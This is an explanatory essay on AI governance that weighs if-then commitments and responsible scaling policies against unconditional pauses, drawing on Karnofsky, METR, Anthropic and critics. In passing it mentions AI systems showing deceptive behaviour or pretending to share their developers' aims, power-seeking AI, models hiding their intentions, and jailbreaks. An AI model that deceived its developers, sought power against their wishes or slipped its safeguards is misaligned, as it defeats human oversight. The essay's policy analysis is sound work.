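# If-then commitments as a politically feasible alternative to pausing AI development

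## What an if-then commitment is and which pauses it was set against

An if-then commitment is a promise by an AI developer, or a rule from a regulator, that if a model has capability X, the developer will delay deployment or further development until protections Y are in place. The idea took shape in 2023, within months of a public call for AI companies to stop training more powerful models. Its supporters offered it as a measure that companies and governments could accept without first agreeing on how large the danger is or how soon it will come.

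If-then commitments mostly apply to large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Each generation can do things the last could not, and developers cannot reliably predict what those will be. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Anyone who obtains that file can run the model without its owner's controls and can undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. If a model has a dangerous capability, customers could therefore misuse it and thieves could copy it, and most if-then commitments address both risks.

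Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, gave a general account of the idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. The commitments he describes have four parts. The first is the threshold, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire. It is the capability in the "if" clause, defined by what a model can do, whatever the model's size or cost. The second is an evaluation, which tests whether a model has that capability or is getting close to it. Because tests are imperfect and models improve in jumps, a developer can set the test to trigger a response before a model reaches the dangerous capability, and this margin is called the buffer. The third is mitigations, the protections in the "then" clause, which are chiefly safeguards against misuse and security for the model's weights. The fourth is delay, which means that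 if a model reaches the capability before the mitigations are ready, the developer waits until they are.

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) has nearly the same list. METR, then called ARC Evals, is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Its list adds accountability, which includes ways for outsiders to verify that a developer is keeping its commitments and a procedure that prevents the developer from changing the policy hastily or secretly.

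Both also allowed for an escape clause, which weakens the delay. METR worried that cautious developers would slow down while careless ones went ahead, so it suggested that a developer might keep scaling if it judged the risk from its rivals unacceptably high and had exhausted every other way of preventing it, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Karnofsky's short sample wording would let a developer drop the commitment if a rival that had not made it were close to building a more capable model. He refers readers to METR's longer text for detail, but a company that adopted only the short version would be making a considerably weaker promise.

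### Karnofsky's example: a model that could advise a novice

Most of the 2024 paper is about a single case, a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make such a weapon, and even fewer also want to. Karnofsky worries that a capable enough model, if widely available, would remove lack of expertise as a barrier.

Karnofsky's imagined user has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and no deep expertise or experience in the field. The model crosses the threshold if its interactive advice would give this person a substantial chance (for instance, greater than 10 percent) of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Karnofsky gives all of these numbers in footnotes as illustrations, and he did not copy the example from any one company's policy. OpenAI used a similar threshold at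 the time but assumed a user with some basic training, such as an introductory biology course.

Karnofsky does not specify how much damage counts as catastrophic. As a point of reference, he cites estimates for Covid-19, including 7 to 13 million excess deaths. Anthropic (2023), the company that makes Claude, set a far lower threshold in its first policy of this type, at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Two developers could therefore adopt Karnofsky's exact sentence and still make quite different commitments.

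In an ideal evaluation, developers would give the model to people who fit the description, ask them to carry out the project, and compare their success with that of a control group without the model. Nobody can run that experiment, so developers can either run safer laboratory approximations, which are slow and expensive, or ask the model questions that are strictly easier than the task itself. If the model does poorly on these questions, the developer can argue that it would make a poor adviser. A good result is much less informative, because a model that can answer biology questions may still be unable to guide a beginner through a difficult project.

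Suppose the model does cross the threshold. Two conditions then apply:

- Deployment: the developer may offer the model only in ways in which a determined person would reliably fail to get such advice from it. Training the model to refuse is one method, and monitoring its use is another. A red team, a group that tries to break the safeguards, checks whether they hold.
- Storage: the developer may keep the weights only where a terrorist, alone or in an organisation, would be highly unlikely to obtain them.

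A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not deploy the model, or even store it. To avoid possessing such a model, a company has to stop training before it makes one, so in practice the pause starts when tests show that its models are nearing the threshold. METR's 2023 version of the same example was a little more lenient. A developer without adequate security would protect its existing weights as well as it could and train no further models with such capabilities until its security improved.

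The storage condition does not require protection against theft by governments. Karnofsky treats security that could resist foreign intelligence services as a major goal for later, and doubts that anyone can make it impenetrable. A developer that took the deployment condition literally could not release an open model, whose weights anyone can download, because with current techniques any user can strip its safeguards. Karnofsky sees a case for that rule but does not settle on it, because a particular risk might not outweigh the large benefits of open models.

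If a model is well below the threshold, the commitment requires almost nothing beyond the tests. Karnofsky considers this one of its main advantages, because people who think the danger is remote would expect to give up very little.

### Three proposals that go by the name of a pause

The best-known call for a pause is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter with more than 31,000 signatures. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that same month, for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and it called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols,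 with outside auditors, strict enough to make systems that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

The request was narrower than it is often thought to be. Nine days after the letter, the Future of Life Institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it was not asking for an end to all AI research or to the use of products already on the market. It did not ask chip makers to stop either.

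Some of the people who developed if-then commitments thought a much larger halt would be ideal. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) wrote that if everyone shared his view of the risks, he would want a global pause, backed by regulation, on general improvements to AI capabilities, on building the hardware most useful for large training runs, and on algorithmic advances that would contribute to those improvements. The pause would end when developers could take a further step with negligible risk of catastrophe, and resume before the next step they could not take safely. He thought it might be right to alternate between pauses and small advances for decades.

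Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who contributed much of the design of if-then commitments, considered a partial halt in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). He argued that if only Western countries stopped large training runs while factories kept producing chips, some of the work would move to laxer jurisdictions, and developers would catch up faster after the halt by using the accumulated hardware. He thought such a halt would have an ambiguous effect on catastrophic risk. He also thought a durable, global and enforced pause that included hardware would reduce risk more than even very good if-then commitments.

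A conditional pause is the delay built into an if-then commitment. It starts only when a model reaches a threshold before the mitigations are ready, and it ends when they are. METR wrote that some imaginable capabilities, such as the potential to cause human extinction, would require protections far beyond anything available, and that a developer might commit to pause indefinitely if a model acquired such capabilities. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, explores a scheme in which several developers would pause together once one of them found a model with sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

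A hypothetical case shows how the proposals differ. In the summer of 2023, a developer is halfway through training a model more powerful than GPT-4. Its security could not stop a capable criminal group from stealing the weights, and it has no tested safeguards against weapons-related misuse. The developer's obligations depend on which proposal is in force and, under a conditional pause, on what its evaluations have found.

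| Proposal | Tests put the model far below the weapons-adviser threshold | Tests put the model close to the threshold | When work may resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month halt | Stop the training run; go on selling existing products and doing other research | The same | After six months at the earliest |
| Long global halt | Stop the run and all work on general capabilities; chip makers stop building the relevant hardware; every other developer stops too | The same | When the next step carries negligible catastrophic risk, possibly after decades |
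| Conditional pause | Continue the run, repeat the tests at intervals, and start building the missing protections | Stop the run until the weights are secure; withhold the model until the misuse safeguards hold | When the mitigations are ready |

Test results don't affect the six-month and global halts in the table, which are unconditional, but they determine whether the conditional pause takes effect. The proposals disagree more deeply about who bears the burden of proof. The open letter would stop work on stronger models until experts have grounds for confidence that it is safe, while an if-then commitment lets work continue until a test gives grounds for alarm. A test that missed a danger would therefore let the developer in the example continue, and METR acknowledged this reliance on testing when it wrote that the approach works if the evaluations are sufficiently accurate.

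A conditional pause can still be stricter than the other proposals in some cases. If the developer's tests put the model close to the threshold and securing the weights takes two years, the pause lasts four times as long as the open letter's six-month minimum. A capability threshold can also catch a model that a limit on new training runs would miss, because developers often make a finished model more capable through better prompting, extra tools or a little additional training. Anthropic's first policy counted a capability as present if such techniques could bring it out for less than 1 percent of the original training cost.

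The case for if-then commitments has always rested on a judgment about what companies and governments would agree to. None of the early defenders claimed that a conditional pause was the best policy imaginable. Karnofsky wrote that if it were up to him, the world would pause immediately. Christiano thought an immediate pause would be the safest action in an ideal world, but that the risk from 2023 models was low enough for a company to defensibly continue if it had a good plan for detecting and reacting to danger. METR edited its page in October 2023 after readers complained that it might seem to present conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate pause that the world could achieve globally and reliably.

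### Who developed the idea, and what they stood to gain

In 2023, METR and Anthropic used the name "responsible scaling policy". "Scaling" is the industry's term for making models more capable, mainly by using more computing power. METR credited Christiano with much of the intellectual content and design, and Karnofsky and Chris Painter with help on framing and language. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023, a week before METR published its own account. In its announcement, Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for originating the framework that inspired the policy.

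That document contains all four parts. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories handling dangerous pathogens. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate itself without human help. Anthropic promised to have the level 3 security measures in place before training such a model and the misuse safeguards in place before deploying it, and to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its protections fell behind its models' capabilities. It left level 4 undefined but promised to define it before first training a level 3 model.

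OpenAI published a first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The framework graded risk as low, medium, high or critical, and did not allow OpenAI to deploy a model whose risk stayed above medium after mitigation, or to keep developing one whose risk stayed above high. Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework, which linked "if" to "then" more loosely. It named critical capabilities and listed possible mitigations, but at first left the company to choose mitigations for each capability case by case. By the time of Karnofsky's paper, sixteen companies had said they would produce broadly similar frameworks before an international AI summit in France in 2025.

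Karnofsky's 2024 paper called all of these documents "if-then commitments", a term he credits in his acknowledgements to *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (October 2023). Anthropic (2026) later used the term for its original policy, in the announcement that replaced that policy's central promises with a looser scheme.

Several people who made the case had a stake in it. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. He disclosed the marriage at the top of *We're Not Ready*, along with a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife. He also sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) reported, with the company's confirmation, that he joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on the Responsible Scaling Policy, a few months after the Carnegie Endowment paper appeared.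 His profile page at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, *Holden Karnofsky*, describes the design of that policy as a focus of his job. An Anthropic employee wrote another early defence, *RSPs are pauses done right*. METR advised Anthropic on its policy and also published a guide to what a good policy should contain.

An AI company loses far less from a rule that lets it work until a test signals danger than from an order to stop today, so these interests all favor the conditional rule. Karnofsky and Christiano went against those interests when they said that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation and that regulators should demand more than companies would choose for themselves. The defenders' disclosures and concessions make it hard to see the idea as merely a way to protect the industry. But their most important judgment, that a broad coalition would form around conditional pauses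 and not around an immediate one, was also the one that suited Anthropic best, so it needs support from people and events outside the company.

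## Agreeing on the response without agreeing on the risk

The hope for a broad coalition behind conditional pauses rests on an argument with four steps:

1. People disagree about how likely AI models are to gain a given dangerous capability, and about how soon.
2. They may still agree on what a developer should do if a model does gain it.
3. Until then the commitment costs little, so anyone who thinks the capability remote expects to pay for tests and not much else.
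4. People who disagree about the danger can therefore accept the same commitment.

In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI (AI with goals its developers did not intend) at between 10 and 90 percent if sufficiently advanced AI were developed fairly soon and in roughly the current way. He knew that many people would reject that estimate. Some thought such risks were far off or ridiculous. Others thought they were real and near, but expected safety research to keep up, partly because researchers would learn more from more capable models. Still others thought the risks were real but perhaps small, and cared more about keeping the United States ahead of other countries. Karnofsky thought all of these people should support responsible scaling policies, and that a wider consensus would make well-designed regulation easier to get.

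Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment paper calls the commitment an "appealing compromise", because people who expect the weapons-adviser capability soon can expect important protections soon, while sceptics give up little. He hoped the two sides in the dispute over open models could likewise stop arguing about whether such models are good or bad and ask which capabilities would make a release too dangerous.

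*Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reduces a safety framework to asking a developer which capabilities it would today consider itself unprepared to handle. A developer can answer that question without making a forecast. Governments could use the same approach. Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, described a proposal for a "blueprint" that would match possible conditions, such as model capabilities or demonstrated harms, to candidate policy responses, and noted that it closely resembled if-then commitments.

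### A model of the bargain

A simple calculation shows why the argument is attractive and which assumptions it depends on. The numbers in this example are invented. Let p be the chance that the capability arrives, L the loss that the mitigation would avert if the capability arrived, C the cost of the mitigation, E the cost of testing, and K the cost of pausing now.

Under the commitment, society pays E whatever happens. If the capability arrives, it also pays C and avoids L. The commitment is worth having if

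p(L − C) > E.

A pause costs K whatever happens. If it averts the whole loss, it is worth having if

pL > K.

Suppose that L = 100, C = 20, E = 0.5 and K = 30. The commitment is then worth having if p is above 0.5/80, or about 0.6 percent, while the pause needs p to be above 30 percent. A sceptic who puts p at 2 percent and a worrier who puts it at 50 percent would reckon their expected gains as follows:

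| | Sceptic (p = 2 percent) | Worrier (p = 50 percent) |
|---|---|---|
| If-then commitment | 0.02 × 80 − 0.5 = 1.1 | 0.5 × 80 − 0.5 = 39.5 |
| Pause now | 0.02 × 100 − 30 = −28 | 0.5 × 100 − 30 = 20 |

The sceptic and the worrier both gain from the commitment, but only the worrier gains from the pause. Anyone whose estimate lies between 0.6 and 30 percent will, like the sceptic, favour the commitment and reject the pause, so people can disagree widely about the risk and still agree on the response. The range is wide because the commitment imposes its large cost, C, only if the capability arrives, while the pause imposes its cost at once.

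The worrier also does better under the commitment than under the pause, even if the capability were certain to arrive (79.5 against 70). This result is suspect, since many worried people did want a pause. It comes from the generous assumptions that tests detect the capability in time, the developer keeps its promise, and the mitigation averts as much harm as a pause would.

### Where the bargain breaks down

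Some sceptics accept that the capability may well arrive but doubt it would do much harm. In the weapons case, they might think a novice with an excellent adviser would still fail because they couldn't get the materials. Karnofsky acknowledged that tight controls on supplies such as synthetic DNA could stop even people with expert advice from making these weapons. If such a sceptic puts L at 10, the mitigation costs twice what it saves, and the commitment is not worth making at any value of p.

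The Carnegie Endowment paper contains no argument that would persuade this person. Karnofsky wrote that the balance of costs and benefits depends on which weapons count as catastrophic and how much risk they pose. He then provisionally assumed a version of the commitment whose benefits exceed its costs, or in the model's terms, that L is greater than C. That assumption is reasonable for explaining a mechanism, but whether it holds is one of the main things sceptics dispute.

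This sceptic might sign anyway. At p = 2 percent, the expected loss from signing is only 0.7, which is 0.5 for testing plus a 2 percent chance of losing a further 10. Good publicity might make up for that, whereas the same person would lose 29.8 from a pause. The third step of the argument therefore shows that people who think the capability is unlikely expect to lose little by signing, but not that they think the response is justified. If the capability arrives, this signatory faces a net loss of 10 from a response they never thought worthwhile, and has every reason to dispute the test results or reopen the terms. A sceptic who doubted only the likelihood of the capability would then expect to gain 80 by going through with the mitigation.

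Pessimists about mitigation have the opposite complaint. Suppose a pessimist agrees that L would be 100 if the protections worked, but expects them to avert only 30 percent of it. At p = 50 percent, the commitment is worth 0.5 × (30 − 20) − 0.5, or 4.5, and the pause is still worth 20. The pessimist prefers the commitment to nothing but prefers the pause to both. If signing the commitment would end any chance of a pause, pessimists should hold out for a pause if they think its chance is above 22.5 percent (4.5 divided by 20).

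Karnofsky conceded in 2024 that the framework was unlikely to be conservative enough for some people who think the risks are huge and imminent. His earlier answer to them, in *We're Not Ready*, was that signing up to such commitments need not rule out a pause. People who agree that certain conditions would justify a pause can still believe that others would too, and they can revise the list later. He thought the most valuable step was to agree that a pause needs preparation at all. How good this answer is depends on whether agreeing on conditions makes a stricter rule easier to get or leads politicians to treat the issue as settled. Whether pessimists should accept the framework also depends on how feasible a pause was to begin with.

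Another weakness of the model is that it counts costs and benefits for society as a whole, while the early commitments came from single companies. If one developer adopts the mitigation and its rivals release equally capable models without it, the developer may avert only 15 of the 100 and still bear the full cost of 20. People who want the United States to stay ahead could raise the same objection to a rule that bound only American companies. An escape clause reassures them by cancelling the delay if rivals proceed without the mitigation. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account of the revision he led at Anthropic, Karnofsky (2026) wrote that getting responsible developers to slow down alone was never part of his model of these policies. The argument from disagreement therefore supports a rule for all developers much better than a promise by one.

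C also varies greatly between thresholds. Anthropic reported in 2026 that it had put its level 3 safeguards in place at reasonable cost, including classifiers, programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous material. For higher levels, its staff generally understood the old policy to require protection against theft by state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve this in the time he expected to have without pausing, potentially for years, or prioritising security so heavily that the effect would be similar. If C rises from 20 to 80 in the model, the commitment needs p to be above 2.5 percent, and the sceptic who puts p at 2 percent no longer supports it.

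### Disagreements that move into the wording

The parties to an if-then commitment don't have to agree on how likely the triggering capability is or when it will arrive, as long as none of them thinks it so unlikely that even testing for it is a waste. But they still have to decide where the threshold lies, which mitigation is sufficient, and who must prove what when the evidence is unclear. People with different views of the danger will tend to want different answers.

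Even people who take the danger equally seriously can disagree about what response is enough. In *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had some sympathy for the view that security matters little when a model first becomes useful to amateur weapon-makers, but he thought it far more important once a model could substantially speed up AI research. He wanted Anthropic's first threshold for AI research to trigger level 4 security, one level above what the company required, and he thought that even level 4 would fail against a determined state. He was disputing which safeguards the threshold should trigger, not when a model would reach it.

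Anthropic staff had all accepted the same wording for the level 3 security standard, but when they had to implement it, they disagreed about what it meant. Karnofsky recalls that some took it to mean that even a technically sophisticated employee with authorised access could not steal a model's weights, while others thought it did not cover such insiders. He considered the first reading unrealistic in the time available, and thought the company probably met the second even without some of the controls it had worked hardest on.

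The question of proof is harder still, because the answer determines who bears the burden. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, points out that Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, since doing so would trigger very costly mitigations or even a pause. Karnofsky, who experienced this inside the company, described enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he did not think the company had made unreasonable calls. In the model, everyone observes whether the capability has arrived, but in practice somebody has to announce it, and the larger C is, the more that person's employer stands to gain from a negative finding.

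Anthropic had also hoped that thresholds would narrow the disagreement about risk. When a model reached one, the company would show its evidence to other developers and governments and urge them to act too. In 2026 it reported "some of this effect" but concluded that the plan had largely failed, partly because test results were too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Karnofsky was a little more positive, writing that companies acknowledged greater risk and invested more in safeguards as models improved on the tests. Both accounts come from the company that wrote the policy, but Anthropic had little to gain by admitting that one of its main hopes had failed, which makes the admission more credible.

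### Six candidate thresholds

By late 2024 several companies had published thresholds, mostly without explaining how they had chosen them. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, tried to supply the missing reasoning. He identified six capabilities that had a plausible route to very large harm and for which adequate protections would be difficult and slow to build. The harm qualified if there was a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing society more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. Each capability also had to be described specifically enough to guide the design of tests, and had to be one that might emerge relatively soon.

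| Capability | Damage Karnofsky thought plausible | Response he suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Advise a non-expert well enough to produce and release a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon | Trillions of dollars or more, judging by Covid-19 | Reliable safeguards against misuse; secure weights |
| Bring several moderately resourced state weapons programmes up to the level of a well-resourced team of top experts in 2023 | Potentially much more than a natural pandemic | The same, but strong enough to resist attackers with state support |
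| Bring a moderately resourced state's remote cyber operations up to the level of the best intelligence services | Hard to estimate | Assess the benefit to attackers and defenders before wide release; then perhaps very strong safeguards and security |
| Dramatically speed up the discovery or exploitation of valuable new software vulnerabilities | Perhaps tens of billions of dollars a year | Similar to the response for cyber operations |
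| Dramatically increase the effect of professional persuasion per dollar spent | Hard to quantify; includes damage to the legitimacy of elections | A closer review, followed by tight restrictions or, in some cases, wide access |
| Do the work of a top AI company's main research teams at similar cost, or by any means dramatically accelerate AI progress beyond its 2022–2024 pace | Speculative, with stakes that some people extend to human extinction | Security against strong espionage programmes; a plan for detecting and avoiding AI that seeks power against its developers' wishes; possibly international coordination |

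The criteria bring back some of the disagreement that the commitment was supposed to set aside. L in the model is an average over possible outcomes, so it depends on how likely harm is once the capability exists. Two people who agree on what an AI model can do may still disagree about how many terrorists would try to use it or how quickly defenders would adapt. Karnofsky gave fraud as an example of rapid adaptation, since banks might improve detection after early incidents, before the losses became very large. The requirement that a capability might emerge soon also brings back disagreement about timing. The parties can sign a finished commitment without agreeing on dates, but whoever compiles the list needs a rough view of them.

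Karnofsky compiled his list after talking to company teams, the American and British AI safety institutes and specialists in the relevant fields. He and several collaborators roughly estimated the damage with and without strong protections. None of the work on how these harms might happen had yet been published in detail, and he offered no firm conclusions. He argued that companies were building more powerful models without waiting for consensus or full cost-benefit analysis, so they should not wait for either before committing to protections. This is a persuasive reason to write a first draft, but it will not persuade someone who puts L at 10 to pay for strong protections.

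The argument works best for the novice weapons adviser. Hardly anyone thinks such a capability would be acceptable in a freely available product, and the response follows fairly directly from the danger. The two cyber thresholds are weaker, as Karnofsky said. He used NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack with estimated damages of $10 billion, as his reference point, and noted that many years have no attack on that scale. A model that finds vulnerabilities might also help the people who repair software at least as much as it helps attackers. If it helped the people who repair software more, restricting it would do net harm, and L would be negative.

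Persuasion is an awkward case because the "if" is easier to settle than the "then". Researchers already estimate what it costs to change a vote by canvassing or television advertising, so they could run a randomised trial to see whether an AI chat does it for much less. If it does, developers would still have to decide whether to allow it. Forbidding political persuasion would leave the tool to people who break the rules or steal the weights, but permitting it may make political power easier to buy. Karnofsky thought that the best response might in some cases be to allow it widely. Two people could therefore agree completely on the test and want opposite responses, so the second step of the argument fails.

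AI research has the highest stakes and is perhaps the hardest case. Karnofsky estimated that the top teams each had no more than a few hundred researchers and engineers, and that a model able to stand in for them could amount to adding hundreds of thousands more. Progress might then be too fast for anyone to prepare for each new danger in turn, so he wanted protections against a wide variety of risks in place beforehand. One of those protections was a plan for dealing with AI that seeks power, ideally supported by a wide consensus of alignment researchers, who study how to give AI systems the intended goals. The parties can postpone their disagreement about the risk only until they have to judge whether this plan is good enough, because an expert who thinks the problem is easy will approve a plan that another expert thinks is hopeless.

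Karnofsky proposed narrowing the argument about where a threshold lies by using a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that a developer could in principle run within a year or so. For example, a model might have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a biological weapon. A model that passed might still lack the dangerous capability, but nobody would have a practical way to check. Karnofsky suggested that developers should then arguably assume a strong possibility that the capability is present and act accordingly. This rule settles part of the burden of proof in advance and is much harder to reinterpret than OpenAI's phrase "meaningfully improved assistance", but someone still has to pay for a slow and expensive test.

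### Thresholds that people might have written in 2020

Critics of the industry object that AI has already passed the thresholds that sensible people would once have chosen. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an online essay, proposes that developers act as if they had written commitments several years ago and do whatever those would have required. It argues that people in 2020 might well have called for a pause if an AI system showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour, or pretended to share its developers' aims, and that systems have since met such conditions or come close. Because nobody knows which mitigations are appropriate, it concludes that companies should stop development at least until AI safety researchers agree on them and developers have fully implemented them.

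The essay also answers those who dispute whether a system really crossed a given line. It argues that developers should restrict a system when it looks potentially dangerous, without waiting until it is definitely dangerous. In one case, the system fell just short of the imagined mark, so the essay treats the result as only slightly less worrying. This is the old dispute over the burden of proof, and the essay interprets the conditional rule as supporters of an immediate pause would.

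The objection identifies a real weakness in the bargain. People choose thresholds while they seem distant, when p is low and a strict promise is easy to make. As a model approaches the threshold, the promise becomes harder to keep, and the developer has more reason to re-examine its wording. The developer can then say that the old condition was naive, that the behaviour appeared only in an artificial test, or that the real danger begins somewhat later. Each of these statements may be true, but a developer that repeated them at every threshold would never have to stop.

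The best reply is that the imagined commitments of 2020 lack most of what makes an if-then commitment work. Nobody could have broken them, because nobody made them. They also have no definite "then", because the essay says that the right mitigations are unknown. A halt until researchers agree on the answer could last indefinitely, and a sceptic would have had no reason to agree to one. The conditions would also fail some of Karnofsky's tests for a threshold. Deceptive behaviour in an experiment is evidence about how a system might act, but a weak system that deceives its testers does not by itself make a $10 billion catastrophe possible. People have also learned more since 2020, and a commitment that nobody could revise would preserve its original mistakes. Karnofsky warned in 2024 that many of the tests and protections of the day could look ill-conceived after another year or two.

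A written commitment with a definite response has worked better at least once. In May 2025, Anthropic could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from its newest model was low, so it activated the level 3 protections against chemical and biological misuse that its policy required. Staff had been working towards these protections because the policy named them, and Karnofsky believes the company would not otherwise have achieved the same resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules).

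The reply is weaker for thresholds that a company has published together with the response. A developer may have good reasons to revise these too, but "we have learned more since then" is a convenient reason for a company that would otherwise soon have to keep its promise. That reason is more convincing if the developer gives its evidence well before a model comes near the threshold, and if someone who would lose nothing from stopping agrees.

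## Whether a pause was politically out of reach

Someone who thinks the danger is large and would prefer a pause has good reason to settle for an if-then commitment if a pause is unobtainable, and much less reason otherwise. Defenders of if-then commitments gave two reasons for not campaigning for a pause, often without distinguishing them. They thought that governments and companies would not agree to one, and that any pause governments did agree to might be badly designed and could even leave the world in more danger. These claims need different evidence, because a swing in public opinion could make a pause obtainable without improving its design.

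In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano thought governments were unlikely to adopt a global, lasting and enforced pause without much clearer evidence of serious risk, and he did not want such a pause to be the only option considered. He was also unsure that a halt in Western countries alone would help.

### Pauses that could make things worse

In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky named four outcomes that he feared from a campaign for an immediate pause:

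- Some countries stop, and many researchers move elsewhere to carry on.
- Governments temporarily ban large training runs but allow other sources of progress, including better algorithms, cheap improvements to finished models and more chips.
- The rules have so many loopholes that they amount to an honour system. Cautious people leave AI development and the rest race ahead.
- Governments pass nothing, or regulate the release of models but not their training, and the cautious people leave anyway.

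He thought a partial pause would probably be good if it was a US law against training runs larger than those behind the best existing models, had broad public support, and was intended to last until scientists could convincingly put a limit on the risk. He would have accepted weak enforcement at first, no progress abroad and no restrictions on chips or algorithms, because the law would show other countries how seriously the United States took the threat. He expected a pause to do harm if it rested on executive orders, enforcement was patchy and the next party in power was likely to overturn the orders. He had little confidence in either judgment, but together they suggest that he cared more about how long a pause would last than about how much it covered. A pause lasts if the public supports it, so his worry about bad pauses was largely about political will.

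The temporary ban on training runs raises a more technical problem, which AI researchers call hardware overhang. Suppose a government bans large runs for two years, and the price of computing halves in that time, which is close to its historical rate. Suppose also that better methods halve the computing needed for a given result every nine months, an estimate from computer vision. When the ban ends, a developer with the same budget can afford about 13 times as much effective computing as before. Developers might then make that increase in one jump, whereas without the ban they would have made it in several steps and could have tested the models at each one.

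Pause advocates had two answers. One reader of Christiano's post argued that investors pay for more chips partly because of large training runs, so stopping the runs would slow the build-up. He added that AI Impacts, a research group, had looked for historical analogues of an overhang and found none. But stopping the runs slows the build-up only as far as training drives demand, since companies also need chips to run the products they already sell. The other answer is to include hardware in the pause, as Karnofsky and Christiano would have done in an ideal world, but that makes the pause harder to get. In the discussion of *We're Not Ready*, one reader thought that stopping hardware for more than ten years would effectively dismantle the chip designer Nvidia, and that the public would not accept the job losses. Another replied that chip makers might keep their lead by developing built-in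 monitoring.

Hardware overhang is a weaker argument for if-then commitments than their defenders implied, because a conditional pause can cause it too. If a developer reaches a threshold and needs two years to secure its weights, chip factories and rival researchers keep working in the meantime. Anthropic used a version of this argument against its own policy in 2026. According to GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI), the company said that if it slowed down to put mitigations in place and others did not, less responsible developers could take the lead. Conditional and unconditional pauses therefore both need to cover many developers, but a conditional pause has the advantage that it may never be necessary.

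Other opponents feared that a pause would never end. Scientists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, but a 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests led to a treaty ban five years later. Germany's suspension of nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima accident was meant to last three months but became part of a plan to close every plant. An AI pause might also last, because nobody knows how to prove that a model is safe if it might be able to hide its intentions. Any country that broke a long ban could become very rich, and as computing became cheaper, enforcement would have to reach more and smaller groups. The opponents thought this could lead to worldwide surveillance, while everyone went without the medical and economic benefits of better AI.

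The fear that a pause would become permanent is in tension with the claim that a pause is unobtainable. A ban lasting decades would need enormous political will, but a pause is supposed to be unobtainable because there is hardly any. Someone could consistently believe that a pause is unlikely but would be permanent if it happened, though its permanence matters less if it is unlikely to happen at all. If-then commitments don't remove the risk of permanence either. METR had already suggested that some capabilities might justify an indefinite pause, and crossing a threshold with no known mitigation would also lead to one.

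### Whether calling a pause unrealistic makes it so

Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who called good scaling policies "pauses done right", helped draft the company's policy. He argued that anyone who wants a pause, rather than a permanent stop, must have some condition for ending it, and should campaign to have that condition written into companies' policies and then into law. He thought companies and governments would give up future profits more readily than present ones, and could not act on a call for a pause that lacked details. He also thought early successes would give advocates more influence to win larger ones. He sympathised with people who wanted a complete stop but did not think it realistic yet. If a complete stop ever came, he expected it to take the form of a scaling policy with thresholds that were essentially impossible to meet.

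Moving the condition from the end of the pause to the beginning, as Hubinger advises, shifts the burden of proof and so gives up much of what pause advocates wanted.

Leahy and Gabe, two writers from the AI safety company Conjecture, disputed the claim that a pause was unrealistic. They had discussed a moratorium with safety researchers, investors and politicians, and reported that many people in the field privately thought all progress towards artificial general intelligence should stop, but publicly supported whatever they considered feasible. Outsiders took these public positions at face value and told Leahy and Gabe that most experts saw an acceptable way to continue. People in AI safety explained their caution by the Overton window, the range of policies that the public will take seriously. Leahy and Gabe replied that these people shaped that range themselves.

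Leahy and Gabe blamed scaling policies in particular. METR had presented its proposal as a pragmatic middle ground between a moratorium and doing nothing, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had used the company's policy to portray a moratorium as extreme. Leahy and Gabe wanted METR and Open Philanthropy to declare that in a sane world all such progress would stop. Safety staff at the AI companies would then repeat the message, followed by any company leaders who agreed, and they would all work together against the organisations that kept racing.

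The mechanism is plausible because most legislators cannot judge the risk themselves and so look at what the experts seem to want. A reader who disliked the essay's tone gave an example from a May 2023 Senate hearing. A senator reminded Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that he had once called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Altman responded by talking about jobs, and when another witness pressed him, he said he feared causing significant harm to the world. The same reader noted that Amodei had implied in a podcast that the chance of catastrophe was 10 to 25 percent, but had not told the Senate this.

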